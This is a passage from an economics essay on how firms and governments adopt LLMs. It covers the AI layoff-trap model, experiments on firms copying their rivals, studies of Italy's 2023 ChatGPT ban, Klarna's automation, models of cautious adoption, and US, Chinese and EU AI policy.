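By the same reasoning, a short delay costs much less than a refusal. If the agency spends three extra months testing the tool while its rival uses it, it loses about 0.007, or 12% of a year's profit with the LLM. This assumes that the customers who leave during the delay come back. The delay costs more if they don't, or if the rival learns things in that time that the agency never catches up on.

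### The layoff trap

In the translation example, the shared harm was an assumption. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a harm that could arise from the cost savings themselves. When a company replaces workers with AI, those workers have less money to spend, and part of what they used to spend went to other companies in the same market.

The model has $N$ identical firms, each with the same number of tasks. A worker does a task for a wage $w$, and AI does it for a lower cost $c$. Each firm chooses the fraction $\alpha$ of its tasks to automate. It starts with the easiest tasks, and a friction parameter $k$ sets how quickly the remaining ones get harder to automate.

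Workers who lose their jobs recover a fraction $\eta$ of their income through new jobs or benefits. Workers spend a fraction $\lambda$ of their income on what the sector sells. Each automated task therefore reduces spending in the sector by

$$\ell = \lambda(1-\eta)w.$$

The firms share the sector's revenue equally, so the firm that automated the task bears only $\ell/N$ of this loss. Its rivals bear the rest. A firm looking after its own profit keeps automating until the next task would cost more to hand over than it saves, while firms trying to maximise their joint profit would count the whole loss and stop earlier:

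$$\alpha_{\text{alone}} = \frac{w - c - \ell/N}{k}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{joint}} = \frac{w - c - \ell}{k}.$$

The difference is $\ell(1 - 1/N)/k$. It is zero for a monopolist, which bears the whole loss, and it grows with the number of competitors. The first formula does not include the rivals' choices, so a firm automates just as much even if it knows exactly what the others will do and foresees the fall in spending.

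In an illustrative example from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, there are seven firms, AI costs 30% of a wage, workers spend half their income in the sector, and those who lose their jobs recover 30% of their pay. If the wage and the friction both equal 1, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although 35% would maximize the firms' combined profit. The extra automation loses them about three quarters of the profit that automation could have brought them.

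But they are still slightly better off than with no automation, so this is not a true prisoner's dilemma. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that one arises when there is no friction and automating a task saves less than the spending it destroys. Suppose AI costs 80% of a wage and the other numbers stay the same. Automating a task saves 0.20 and destroys 0.35 of spending, of which the firm bears 0.05. Each firm gains 0.15 per task from its own automation, but when all seven automate, each loses 0.15 per task.

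With these numbers, the full dilemma arises only if AI costs more than 65% of a wage, so it applies to AI that is only a little cheaper than the people it replaces. If AI is much cheaper and there is no friction, the firms all gain from automating everything and would jointly choose to do it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also find that better AI makes the problem worse, but that result is for AI that produces more per task than a person does. Each firm then automates partly to take customers from the others, and those gains cancel out when every firm does the same.

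### A tax on automation, and why other remedies fall short

Their remedy is a tax on each automated task, equal to the part of the loss that falls on other firms:

$$\tau^* = \ell\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right).$$

In the seven-firm example, the tax is 0.30, or 30% of a wage, and it cuts automation from 65% to 35%. The government could spend the revenue on retraining. If retraining helped displaced workers earn more, $\eta$ would rise, less spending would be lost, and the tax could be lowered.

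Most of the other policies that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas examine do not change a firm's decision about whether to automate the next task. A universal basic income, which pays everybody the same amount, raises spending by a fixed sum whether or not the firm automates. A tax on profits takes the same share of whatever the firm earns, so the most profitable choice before the tax is still the most profitable after it. Even so, these policies may well help people who lose their jobs.

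Retraining and employee share ownership do better because both return some of the lost income to people who spend it in the sector. But they close the gap fully only in extreme cases, such as when displaced workers recover all their pay. An agreement among the firms would work if every firm joined and kept to it, but each would earn more by breaking it, and rivals cannot easily see how many tasks a competitor has automated.

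The tax has practical problems. The tax office would have to measure automation inside each firm, for example from payrolls and purchasing records, and decide what counts as an automated task when an LLM does half of someone's job. Firms might also move the work to a country without the tax.

### The weakest assumptions of the layoff model

The case for the tax depends on displaced workers losing income that nobody else replaces. If they move into better-paid jobs, so that $\eta$ exceeds 1, each automated task increases spending. Firms then automate too little, and the right policy is a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, because in studies of earlier waves of layoffs, workers who lost their jobs usually suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. But those studies cover the people who were laid off, and total spending also depends on what everyone else earns.

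The basic model assumes that the firms' owners spend nothing in the sector. This is hard to defend for a whole economy, where owners buy things too. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax the assumption in an extension. Without friction, demand no longer falls once owners spend a share $\ell/(w-c)$ of their profits in the sector. That share is half with the first set of numbers above. In the true prisoner's dilemma it would be more than 100%, so owners' spending could not solve the problem. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also let wages fall as firms automate, which makes workers cheaper to keep and reduces the excess without removing it.

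The model covers a single sector and a single period. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that modelling one sector understates the problem, since laid-off workers cut their spending everywhere. That is true, but call-centre workers spend hardly any of their pay on call centres, so $\lambda$ can be large only if the "sector" is most of the economy. At that scale, the money firms pay for AI also becomes other people's income, and they spend some of it.

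Cheaper or more plentiful goods matter little in the layoff model too. In the Cournot game, customers receive much of the benefit of lower costs. In the basic layoff model, total output does not change, and in the version with more productive AI, the extra output only lowers prices. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their welfare measure leaves out what people gain when their money buys more.

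There is little sign so far that adoption has become a trap. If it had, profits would be falling in the same industries that were laying off large numbers of people, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say more workers would have to be displaced before that happened. They call their finding a "structural vulnerability" and do not claim that a crisis is under way, but they point to individual cases such as the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026 and attributed the cuts to AI.

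Most firms do not seem to be using AI mainly to replace people. Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders?*, asked firms in twelve EU countries for their two main reasons for using AI. Reducing personnel costs came fourth, at 12%, behind improving core processes, at 28%. But a firm that improves its processes may need fewer people later, and managers may prefer not to mention layoffs in a survey.

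### Whether firms react to their rivals

Firms in both models adopt AI because it pays regardless of what their rivals do. In the Cournot game, a rival's adoption slightly reduces an agency's gain from adopting, from 0.031 to 0.027. In the layoff model, a rival's adoption makes no difference to how much a firm automates. Neither model therefore produces the race people often describe, in which each firm speeds up because the others do. If real firms adopt more when they hear that their rivals have, something outside these models is also influencing them.

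It is hard to tell from watching firms whether one adopts because another did, since two competitors may adopt in the same year for the same reason, such as a new subsidy. Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025), in *The Innovation Race*, instead ran an experiment within the Bank of Italy's annual survey of firms. About 3,080 firms estimated what share of similar companies were using AI or robots. The researchers gave a random half of them the actual figure for their industry and size. All the firms then said what share of competitors they expected to use these technologies by 2027, and what they planned to do themselves.

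Firms greatly underestimated adoption among their competitors. In the half that did not receive the figure, 93% had guessed too low, and the average guess was 24.6 percentage points below it. The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because the figure also counted firms that had only planned to adopt by the end of 2024, and some may not have done so.

The correction made firms more likely to plan to use robots. Of the firms that received the figure, 44.3% planned to use robots by 2027, compared with 37.6% of those that did not. Cullen and colleagues estimate that when the share of competitors a firm expects to adopt rises by one percentage point, the firm's own probability of planning to use robots rises by 0.7 points.

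The share of firms planning to use generative AI, which includes LLMs, fell by 0.2 percentage points, and the share planning to use predictive AI rose by 2.1 points. Neither change was statistically significant. But the estimates were too imprecise to rule out increases of about 5 points for generative AI and 7 points for predictive AI, so the effect on AI could have been as large as the effect on robots.

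Cullen and colleagues suggest that firms' plans to use AI were harder to change because about half of the firms already intended to use it and most current users were only experimenting. A firm has less reason to hurry when it hears that its rivals are trying something out than when it hears that they have rebuilt a factory. The figure firms received also combined AI and robots, so they could not tell which their competitors were using.

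The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Competing in the Dark*, a summary of the experiment, predicted that firms would start to respond in the same way to AI as it matured. A later experiment by Baumann and colleagues, a team that includes three of the same researchers, supports this. They worked with 3,316 firms in the European Central Bank's survey for the last quarter of 2025, and this time gave half of them figures on AI investment alone.

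These firms also underestimated their competitors, by 14 points for similar firms in their own country and 7 points for those in Germany, France and Italy. Firms that received the correct figures planned to devote 10.13% of their investment over the next year to AI, about a fifth more than the 8.33% planned by the others.

The two experiments are compatible. The Italian results count only whether a firm planned to use AI at all, so they miss firms that already planned to use it and decided to use it more. The European results would capture that change because they measure the share of its investment that each firm planned to devote to AI. The newer result is the better guide to how firms behave now, though both experiments measured intentions, which firms do not always carry out.

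Firms seemed to respond only to domestic rivals. When a firm raised its estimate of the share of similar firms in its own country investing in AI by one percentage point, it planned to increase the share of its own investment going to AI by 0.57 percentage points. A change in its estimate for Germany, France and Italy had no detectable effect. A firm can still lose business to foreign competitors that use AI, but news of their investment does not seem to drive its plans.

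Firms might follow their rivals because they fear falling behind, or because they take the rivals' choice as a sign that the technology works. The evidence is mixed. In the European experiment, firms reacted more strongly in markets with more domestic competition, which suggests fear of falling behind. In the Italian experiment, the reaction to news about robots was if anything stronger in markets with less competition, but the difference was too uncertain to support a conclusion. Both motives probably play a part.

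A firm's motive for copying its rivals affects how easily it can be careful. If firms treat their rivals' adoption as evidence that a tool works, then news of failures should slow them down too, and copying each other may do little harm. If they are afraid of falling behind, accurate news about rivals makes caution harder even when it contains nothing new about the tool. Cullen and colleagues propose that governments publicise adoption rates as a cheap way to spread new technology. That could help firms that have overlooked something useful, but it would also pressure firms with a good reason to wait.

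Reactions to rivals could also encourage restraint. If firms invest more when they think others are investing, they may invest less when they see others holding back, as in an assurance game. Neither experiment provides much evidence on this, because nearly all the firms had guessed too low, so the correction mostly raised their estimates.

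## What holding back costs a firm that uses LLMs, and what it saves

It is hard to measure what a firm loses by holding back, because firms that don't use LLMs often have little to gain from them. Italy's ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023 avoids this problem, since it took the tool away from people whether or not they wanted to give it up.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, because it saw no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train a model. OpenAI blocked Italian users the same day and restored their access on 28 April, after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) quotes the deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, who feared that Italy would have "a gap compared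 to all other European countries".

The ban came as a surprise and was unrelated to how well Italian firms were doing. Researchers could therefore compare Italians with similar people elsewhere who kept their access, and attribute any new gap between them to the ban.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) measured the effect of Italy's ban on ChatGPT within three weeks of its start, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. They followed more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub in Italy, Austria and France, and compared the Monday and Tuesday before the ban with the Monday and Tuesday after it. Among programmers in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, about half the average of 2.4%. The drop disappeared over the next three working days. Italians also searched more for virtual private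 networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. The researchers suspected that programmers had lost time finding ways around the ban.

A year later they replaced that paper with a larger study that reached a different result. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days on each side of the ban. Overall output did not change, although Italians became about a third less likely to mark a reported problem as solved. But for the first two working days, users who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later were about 10% more likely to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted a larger share of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with faults they could not recognise, though they accept that it may just have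 been a distraction.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found that Italy's ban on ChatGPT reduced beginners' output. The study tracked 88,022 open-source developers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including the whole ban. Italian developers' output, measured by new projects, commits and pull requests, fell by 6.4% during the ban. Among the newest quarter of users, it fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT came back. More experienced users showed no significant change in output.

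Bertomeu and colleagues looked at share prices instead. They paired 228 listed Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe, and counted companies in information or in professional and technical services as exposed to ChatGPT. During the ban, the share prices of exposed Italian companies fell about 9% behind, after allowing for how exposed companies did in the rest of Europe.

| Study | Compared | Result during the ban |
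|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Two working days before and after | Releases down about 50% among programmers with an affiliation, then back to normal |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Four working days before and after | No overall change in output, and more from newer users |
| Bonabi and colleagues | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Output down 6.4%, and down 15.2% among the newest users |
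| Bertomeu and colleagues | Share returns over the four weeks | Exposed companies about 9% behind |

### Why the results differ

The 50% drop deserves little weight. Kreitmeir and Raschky made sixteen comparisons, covering four kinds of activity in two periods for programmers with and without an affiliation. Only one showed a significant effect, about as many as chance alone would produce. Their broader measures of output did not change significantly even in the first two days.

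The disagreement between Kreitmeir and Raschky's second study and the one by Bonabi and colleagues is harder to explain. Bonabi and colleagues attribute it to the second study's short window, because software takes longer than four days to write. But their own weekly estimates show the biggest drop, about 8%, in the first week of the ban, the week that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. The estimates for the second and third weeks are close to zero.

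The two teams also measured output differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a person produced anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much, so a drop from ten commits to eight would show up only in the second measure. This cannot be the whole explanation either, since Kreitmeir and Raschky report similar results when they use counts. Kreitmeir and Raschky also used different comparison countries and defined beginners more broadly. Bonabi and colleagues have better data on the overall effect because they followed more people through the whole ban, but it is still unclear whether beginners gained or lost.

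All the GitHub estimates probably understate the harm a complete loss of LLMs would have done, because GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, still worked in Italy and some people got around the ban. (Kreitmeir and Raschky say that Claude and Google's Bard still worked too, but according to Bonabi and colleagues neither had launched in Europe.) Bonabi and colleagues argue that getting around the ban hardly mattered, because they get similar results from the first week alone, before many people would have had a VPN. That is not very convincing, since searches for VPNs jumped within days.

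The fall in share prices is too large to reflect lost work. A company whose shares are worth 15 times its annual profit would lose about 0.5% of its value if it earned nothing for four weeks. Also, more than half of the measured gap arose because exposed companies outside Italy outperformed unexposed ones by 4.7%. Investors may have feared years of stricter Italian regulation, as Bertomeu and colleagues suggest, which would explain why the shares did not recover in the two months after the ban. Or unrelated news about a few large companies may have affected the estimate, because it weights companies by market value.

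The Italian stock market as a whole did not move significantly. Small and young companies did about 7% worse than large and old ones, which suggests that some established companies benefited when smaller rivals lost a cheap tool.

The study's most useful evidence is about financial analysts, because it compares those who lost access to ChatGPT with competitors who kept it. After the ban, analysts based in Italy became about 11% less likely to issue a forecast for an Italian company than analysts abroad who covered the same company. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the study, focuses on this result and also reports that the ban made forecasts less accurate.

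### What the ban means for firms in 2026

Losing LLMs would probably reduce programmers' output much more now than it did in April 2023, when ChatGPT was four months old and answered questions in a chat window. Current agents write and test whole programs. At the software company described earlier, the main estimate was that AI had raised output by 46%. If taking the tools away only reversed that gain, output would fall by about a third, five times the drop that Bonabi and colleagues found. That company was unusually well placed to benefit from AI, so a third is near the top of the plausible range.

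For most other work, a firm may still lose little by going a month without LLMs. As late as the winter of 2025–26, about nine in ten executives reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity.

The ban also differs from a firm's own decision to hold back. It applied to every Italian firm at once, so customers couldn't switch to an Italian competitor that had ChatGPT, and four weeks is too short for most customers to switch anyway. A firm that holds back alone for a year could lose sales as well as output. But the ban also interrupted people who already relied on the tool, and the slow recovery of the newest programmers suggests that interruption does harm of its own. A firm that has not started using LLMs avoids that harm because its staff still have routines that work without them.

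### Firms that chose to hold back

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, banned answers written by LLMs because too few of them were correct. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite an experiment that supports the decision. Kabir and colleagues asked ChatGPT 517 programming questions and found that 52% of its answers were wrong, and that people who read the wrong answers overlooked the errors 39% of the time.

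Stack Overflow's ban on machine-written answers could protect the quality of its answers, but not its traffic. Burtch and colleagues, whose work Bonabi and colleagues review, found that people asked fewer questions on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT appeared, but found no such effect on Reddit, a general discussion site. Programmers could ask ChatGPT directly, so Stack Overflow would probably have lost them with or without the ban. Accepting machine-written answers would have given them even less reason to visit.

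A ban inside a firm is harder to enforce, because employees can use a chatbot without telling anyone. People quickly looked for ways around the Italian ban. Many companies forbid VPNs on their networks, so Kreitmeir and Raschky think people did this mostly on their own devices. An employee whose firm bans LLMs can likewise paste a client's contract into a chatbot on a phone. The firm then risks a leak or a mistake with no record of what happened, and might have been safer allowing an approved tool with some rules.

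Requiring a person to sign off on the output is a milder form of restraint, and whether it pays depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. Let $p$ be the chance that a draft contains a serious error, $c$ the share of such errors that the reviewer catches, and $L$ what an error costs the firm if it gets through. Review then saves the firm

$$p \times c \times L$$

per draft, on average. Suppose 2% of an insurer's draft letters contain a serious error, a reviewer catches 60% of them, and each error that gets through costs the insurer €100. Review saves €1.20 a letter. If it takes two minutes of an employee's time at €30 an hour, it costs €1, so it is just worth doing.

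Suppose each error also costs the customer €400. Review is then worth €6 a letter to the insurer and customer together, but the insurer counts only its own €1.20. If review takes three minutes instead of two, the insurer saves money by dropping it, even though the customer would be much worse off.

The Swedish payments company Klarna is the best-known example of a firm that automated heavily and then partly stepped back. After its valuation fell from $45.6 billion to $6.7 billion, according to heise online's *After AI offensive*, Klarna froze hiring in 2023 and set out to replace as many employees as possible with AI. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, wanted Klarna to be OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig", Gizmodo reported. The company later said its chatbot did the work of 700 customer-service agents, according to CBS News.

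In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had paid too much attention to cost and that the result was "lower quality", as CX Dive reported. He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. The new scheme had just two freelance agents at that point, according to Fortune (2025), and Siemiatkowski did not want people to see it as a major change. He still expected the workforce to shrink from 3,000 to 2,500 by the end of the year.

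Klarna seems to have kept automating since then. By early 2026 it said its AI was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents, according to Sacra's investor research report *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. The company's own figures may make the chatbot look better than it is. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer, tested it in 2024 and wrote in a post on X, which Fortune quoted, that it recited the help pages and quickly passed him to a person.

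Klarna's experience is therefore weak evidence that a more cautious company would have done better. Such a company would have kept its service quality, but it would also have paid hundreds more agents, and nobody outside Klarna knows how many customers the poorer service drove away. Klarna's experience does show that some automation is easy to undo, since the company could hire people again within months. A firm that can correct its mistakes that easily has less reason to wait.

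### Why faster progress can justify slower adoption

The economic case for waiting is strongest when a mistake is hard to undo. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) ask how fast a whole economy should adopt a new technology that may turn out to be disastrous. They conclude that if the possible damage is large, adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster.

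In their model, each sector uses either an old technology of quality $Q_O$ or a new one of quality $Q_N$. The old technology's quality grows at rate $g_O$, and the new one's grows at a faster rate, $g_N$. With probability $\mu$, the new technology leads to disaster, which arrives at a rate $\lambda$ per year. After a disaster, a sector that uses the new technology suffers damage of $\delta Q_N$ a year, and with probability $\eta$ it cannot switch back to the old one. A school system that has reorganised its teaching around LLMs might be stuck in this way.

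If $\alpha$ measures how well the new technology suits a sector and $\rho$ is the rate at which society discounts the future, the sector should switch only when

$$\alpha Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho - g_O} + \frac{(\delta-\alpha)Q_N}{\rho - g_N}\right].$$

The left side is the immediate gain from switching, and the right side is the expected loss from getting stuck. That loss consists of all future output from the old technology, plus the damage in excess of the new technology's output. As $g_N$ rises towards $\rho$, the last denominator shrinks and the possible loss becomes very large, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong.

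Faster growth also means that a delay loses a smaller share of the total benefit. Suppose society discounts the future at 4% a year. If the technology grows at 2.6% a year, its first year of output is about 1.4% of its total discounted value. If it grows at 3.8%, the first year is only about 0.2%, because most of the value lies far in the future and remains after a year's delay.

Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous and a sector that adopts it has a 50% chance of being unable to go back to the old one. With these numbers, it is best to take a little over 40 years to adopt a slower-growing technology everywhere and almost 60 years for a faster-growing one. The faster-growing one should come into use sooner, after about 9 years rather than 18, because its lead over the old technology widens faster, but it should then spread more gradually.

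These results are not forecasts for LLMs. The long delays depend on damage larger than everything the technology produces in a sector. If the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt faster. The delays also depend on $\eta$. If every sector could go back to the old technology after a disaster, the right side of the condition would be zero, and a sector should switch as soon as the new technology is better.

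A firm has much less reason to wait than society does, because it counts only the damage it would bear itself. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. The platforms might then be among the first to adopt the technology, although they should be among the last. In their model, separate taxes for each sector would correct this. If a government cannot set those taxes accurately, it could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough.

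### When waiting teaches nothing

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, no matter how few sectors use the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that their conclusion depends largely on this assumption. If people can discover a harm only by using the technology, waiting to adopt it also delays the discovery.

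Suppose a tool brings €1 million in benefits a year but has a 35% chance of also doing €3 million of damage a year. The expected loss for one year is €50,000, so a cautious planner would not adopt it. But if everyone uses it for a year, the planner finds out whether it is harmful. There is a 65% chance that it is harmless and can bring another €1 million in the second year, while a harmful tool can be withdrawn. Ignoring discounting, the expected gain over the two years is €600,000.

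If adoption cannot be undone, using the tool everywhere loses €100,000 on average over the two years. Gans assumes that the chance of noticing a harm rises in proportion to use. The best plan in this example is then to start at a little under half scale, which gives an expected gain of about €100,000. (The formulas for the cut-off points in an earlier manuscript, Gans (2024), do not follow from its own payoffs, but the argument survives the correction.)

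A firm can learn something by waiting if laboratory tests can find the harm before people are exposed to it. Societies handle new drugs this way, and a firm can test whether an LLM recommends wrong doses before any patient sees an answer. Laboratory tests are much worse at finding harms that depend on how people react over time. Gans mentions students who lose motivation because AI makes their work harder to assess, and social-media algorithms that look harmless at first but change behaviour later.

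Acemoglu and Lensman are more convincing about harms that would be sudden and permanent, and Gans about harms that build up slowly and visibly. Small trials suit many cases in between. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends more small experiments while the damage can still be limited, instead of a pause. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles similarly propose in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a regulator may require a limited test and then decide whether to allow a public release.

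### The advantages of going second

Even in Gans's model, a single firm can learn while it waits, as long as others go ahead. Klarna's competitors could learn from Siemiatkowski's interviews, without annoying their own customers, that a company can cut too much human support. But firms rarely describe their failures in public, and a report of "lower quality" is less useful to a competitor that doesn't know which questions the chatbot got wrong. A firm can learn some things only by using an LLM itself, such as how to divide work between employees and an agent.

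Falling prices are another reason to wait. Suppose a system costs €100,000 to set up this year and €50,000 next year. A firm that waits saves €50,000 but gives up a year of benefits, so waiting pays if those benefits would have been worth less than €50,000. Waiting is less attractive if customers leave in the meantime. Lower prices also do not guarantee a lower bill, because firms may use the tools more as they improve. At the software company, monthly spending per programmer on the main AI tool rose about twentyfold in nine months.

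A firm that holds back can learn from others only if some of them try LLMs first. Each hospital, for example, has a reason to let others take the risk of using an LLM for triage, but if they all wait, none of them learns anything and useful tools can go unused. If all the hospitals paid for a trial at a few of them, the rest could learn from the results.

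## How states promote adoption and weigh it against caution

A government could organise and pay for shared trials like these. But the largest governments mostly try to speed up AI adoption, because they expect it to make their countries richer and fear that a rival will benefit first. The United States, China and the European Union all have official programmes to spread AI, but each has treated its safety rules differently.

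### How a country is supposed to gain

The broadest gain is higher productivity in many sectors at once. If hospitals, builders and tax offices can each do 2% more with the same staff, the whole country is better off. A country can benefit in this way without being ahead of others. When German factories become more efficient, French factories don't become less so, and French customers may get cheaper machines.

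Countries compete more directly over exports of models and chips, since a foreign buyer that builds its systems around one country's products will buy fewer of another's. The Trump administration offers allies complete packages of AI technology while tightening export controls on adversaries, according to PYMNTS's *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech*. Chinese developers mostly let anyone download their best models for free, which makes the models popular abroad but brings in little money. The non-profit 80,000 Hours estimates in *China’s AI runs on American chips* that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

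Military use is the closest to a pure contest, because a weapon's value depends on what the other side has. Military advantage may also depend less than economic advantage on how widely a country uses AI. A small team with one very capable model might break into an enemy's networks even if hardly any firms at home had adopted AI. A lead of a few months could therefore matter much more to a defence ministry than to an economy ministry.

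### Jeffrey Ding's case for spreading over inventing

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that countries rise more by spreading general-purpose technologies widely than by inventing them first. These are technologies that many industries can use, such as electricity or the computer. Ding disputes the older "leading sectors" theory, in which a country gets ahead by dominating a few new industries early. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024) reviews the book in which he compares the two theories.

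Ding draws his evidence from history. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy, which Ding attributes to the spread of machine tools and standardised parts through American industry. A century later Japan did very well in consumer electronics and memory chips, while American firms of all kinds adopted computers faster. In both cases he gives much of the credit to schools and colleges that trained large numbers of ordinary engineers. He told Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that the leading countries had not necessarily monopolised the newest inventions. He also told The Wire China that he thinks the United States is better than China at spreading technology.

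Suppose AI saves 10% of the labour on the tasks where people use it, and people use it for 20% of the economy's work, so that it saves 2% of all labour. A better model that saves 11% would raise the total to 2.2%, while spreading the old model to 30% of the work would raise it to 3%. With numbers like these, a country that held back its best model for a few months but kept helping firms to use existing ones would lose very little growth. The surveys of executives also support this, since most firms saw no effect on productivity even though capable models had been on sale for years.

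Model quality and adoption are not fully separate, because better models are also easier to put to use. Among programmers on GitHub, the newest agents raised activity far more than autocomplete had. Ding's argument does not support restraint by adopters, because a law office that refuses to use an LLM is an example of the slow spread he warns about.

Ding's theory also covers only part of what governments worry about. Ding (2023) told a Senate committee that his testimony was about economic growth and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews of his book, the political scientist Daniel Drezner called it an "apolitical theory". The objection has some force for AI, because a government that controls the supply of advanced chips can stop a rival from spreading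 the technology at all. The theory would face a further problem if an LLM did much of the research for its successor, because a small lead in invention might then grow by itself.

### The United States

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) begins its policies with a section on removing "red tape and onerous regulation" and has another on adoption. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio, the three officials who signed the introduction, gave competitiveness as the reason for the whole plan, writing that "the AI race is America's to win". According to McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), the plan is not binding by itself but directs federal agencies to remove rules that may slow AI development. Andrews's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* describes it as another attempt to stop individual states from passing their own AI laws.

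By then Trump had already revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order, which required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. The plan kept a smaller role for the government, whose experts evaluate frontier models for national-security risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

When Dario Amodei called for pacing AI development in September 2026, the White House refused. Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that under a moratorium "China will overlap us", as NPR reported in WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Trump accepted that some regulation was needed but gave no specifics, according to Boston 25 News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*.

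David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and still an adviser, objected to a slowdown led by the government but not to a voluntary one. He told the developers to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them. He also accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that would handicap newer rivals, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

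In practice, the American government has been more willing to hold back or otherwise interfere with particular models than to slow development in general. In June, the administration was still debating how to release Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of safety and national-security concerns, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, that the release of an earlier Mythos model had caused "a sea change in Washington".

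### China

China's "AI Plus" programme has the most ambitious adoption targets. In its August 2025 guideline, the State Council, China's cabinet, called for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The guideline does not define how to measure adoption, so it is hard to know what would count as success. Qian warns in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that foreigners often mistake such ambitions for achievements.

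The Chinese government wants cheap models for factories as well as impressive ones. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, in The Straits Times, describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents. Reuters found that Beijing was encouraging developers to train small models on the output of larger ones, which makes AI cheaper to use in manufacturing. This fits Ding's theory better than the idea of a race to build the most capable model.

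China promotes adoption but also imposes binding rules. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated content. The 2023 rules protect users but also enforce political censorship, so they are only partly safety measures in the sense used here.

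Competition influenced these rules too. An early draft required training data to be accurate, but the final version asked companies only to take effective steps to improve it. Regulators aimed equally for "development" and "security". They kept strict control over what the public sees but exempted organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, where China wants faster growth. The 2023 rules therefore don't cover a factory using an LLM to plan production or a developer training its next model.

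### The European Union

The European Commission's main adoption programme is the Apply AI Strategy of October 2025. It directs about €1 billion towards AI in industry and public services, and encourages organisations to consider AI first whenever they have a problem to solve.

A few weeks later the Commission proposed the Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026. It delays the AI Act's main duties for "high-risk" systems. These duties include managing risks, keeping records and making sure that a person can oversee the system. They now start in December 2027 for systems that sort job applicants, grade exams or assess borrowers, 16 months later than planned, and in August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts, a year later than planned.

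The Commission's reasons were that the technical standards for compliance were not ready, and that simpler rules would save businesses money and help them innovate. The second reason was about competitiveness, but the missing standards were also a real problem, because a company that had to guess what the law required might have paid for the wrong safeguards or given up a useful tool.

The delay still disadvantages employers that have a person check automated shortlists, because for another 16 months they must compete with employers that may legally check less. The EU kept its bans on practices such as social scoring and its duties on developers of general-purpose models, including LLMs.

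None of the three governments limits how fast its developers may build more capable models. In the United States, the usual explanation is competition with China, so it matters how much a slowdown would shrink the American lead.

### How far behind China is, and why

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to the research group Epoch AI, which compares public release dates. A December 2026 ChinaTalk analysis of how an American slowdown would affect this gap suggests that the true lead is about two months longer, because American developers often keep their best models in-house for a while and Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly.

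American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates from past experience that this should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP puts the actual lead at about half that and attributes the difference, about 6.5 months, to distillation, which Toner (2026) described to a Senate committee as prompting one model to produce outputs that can be used to train another.

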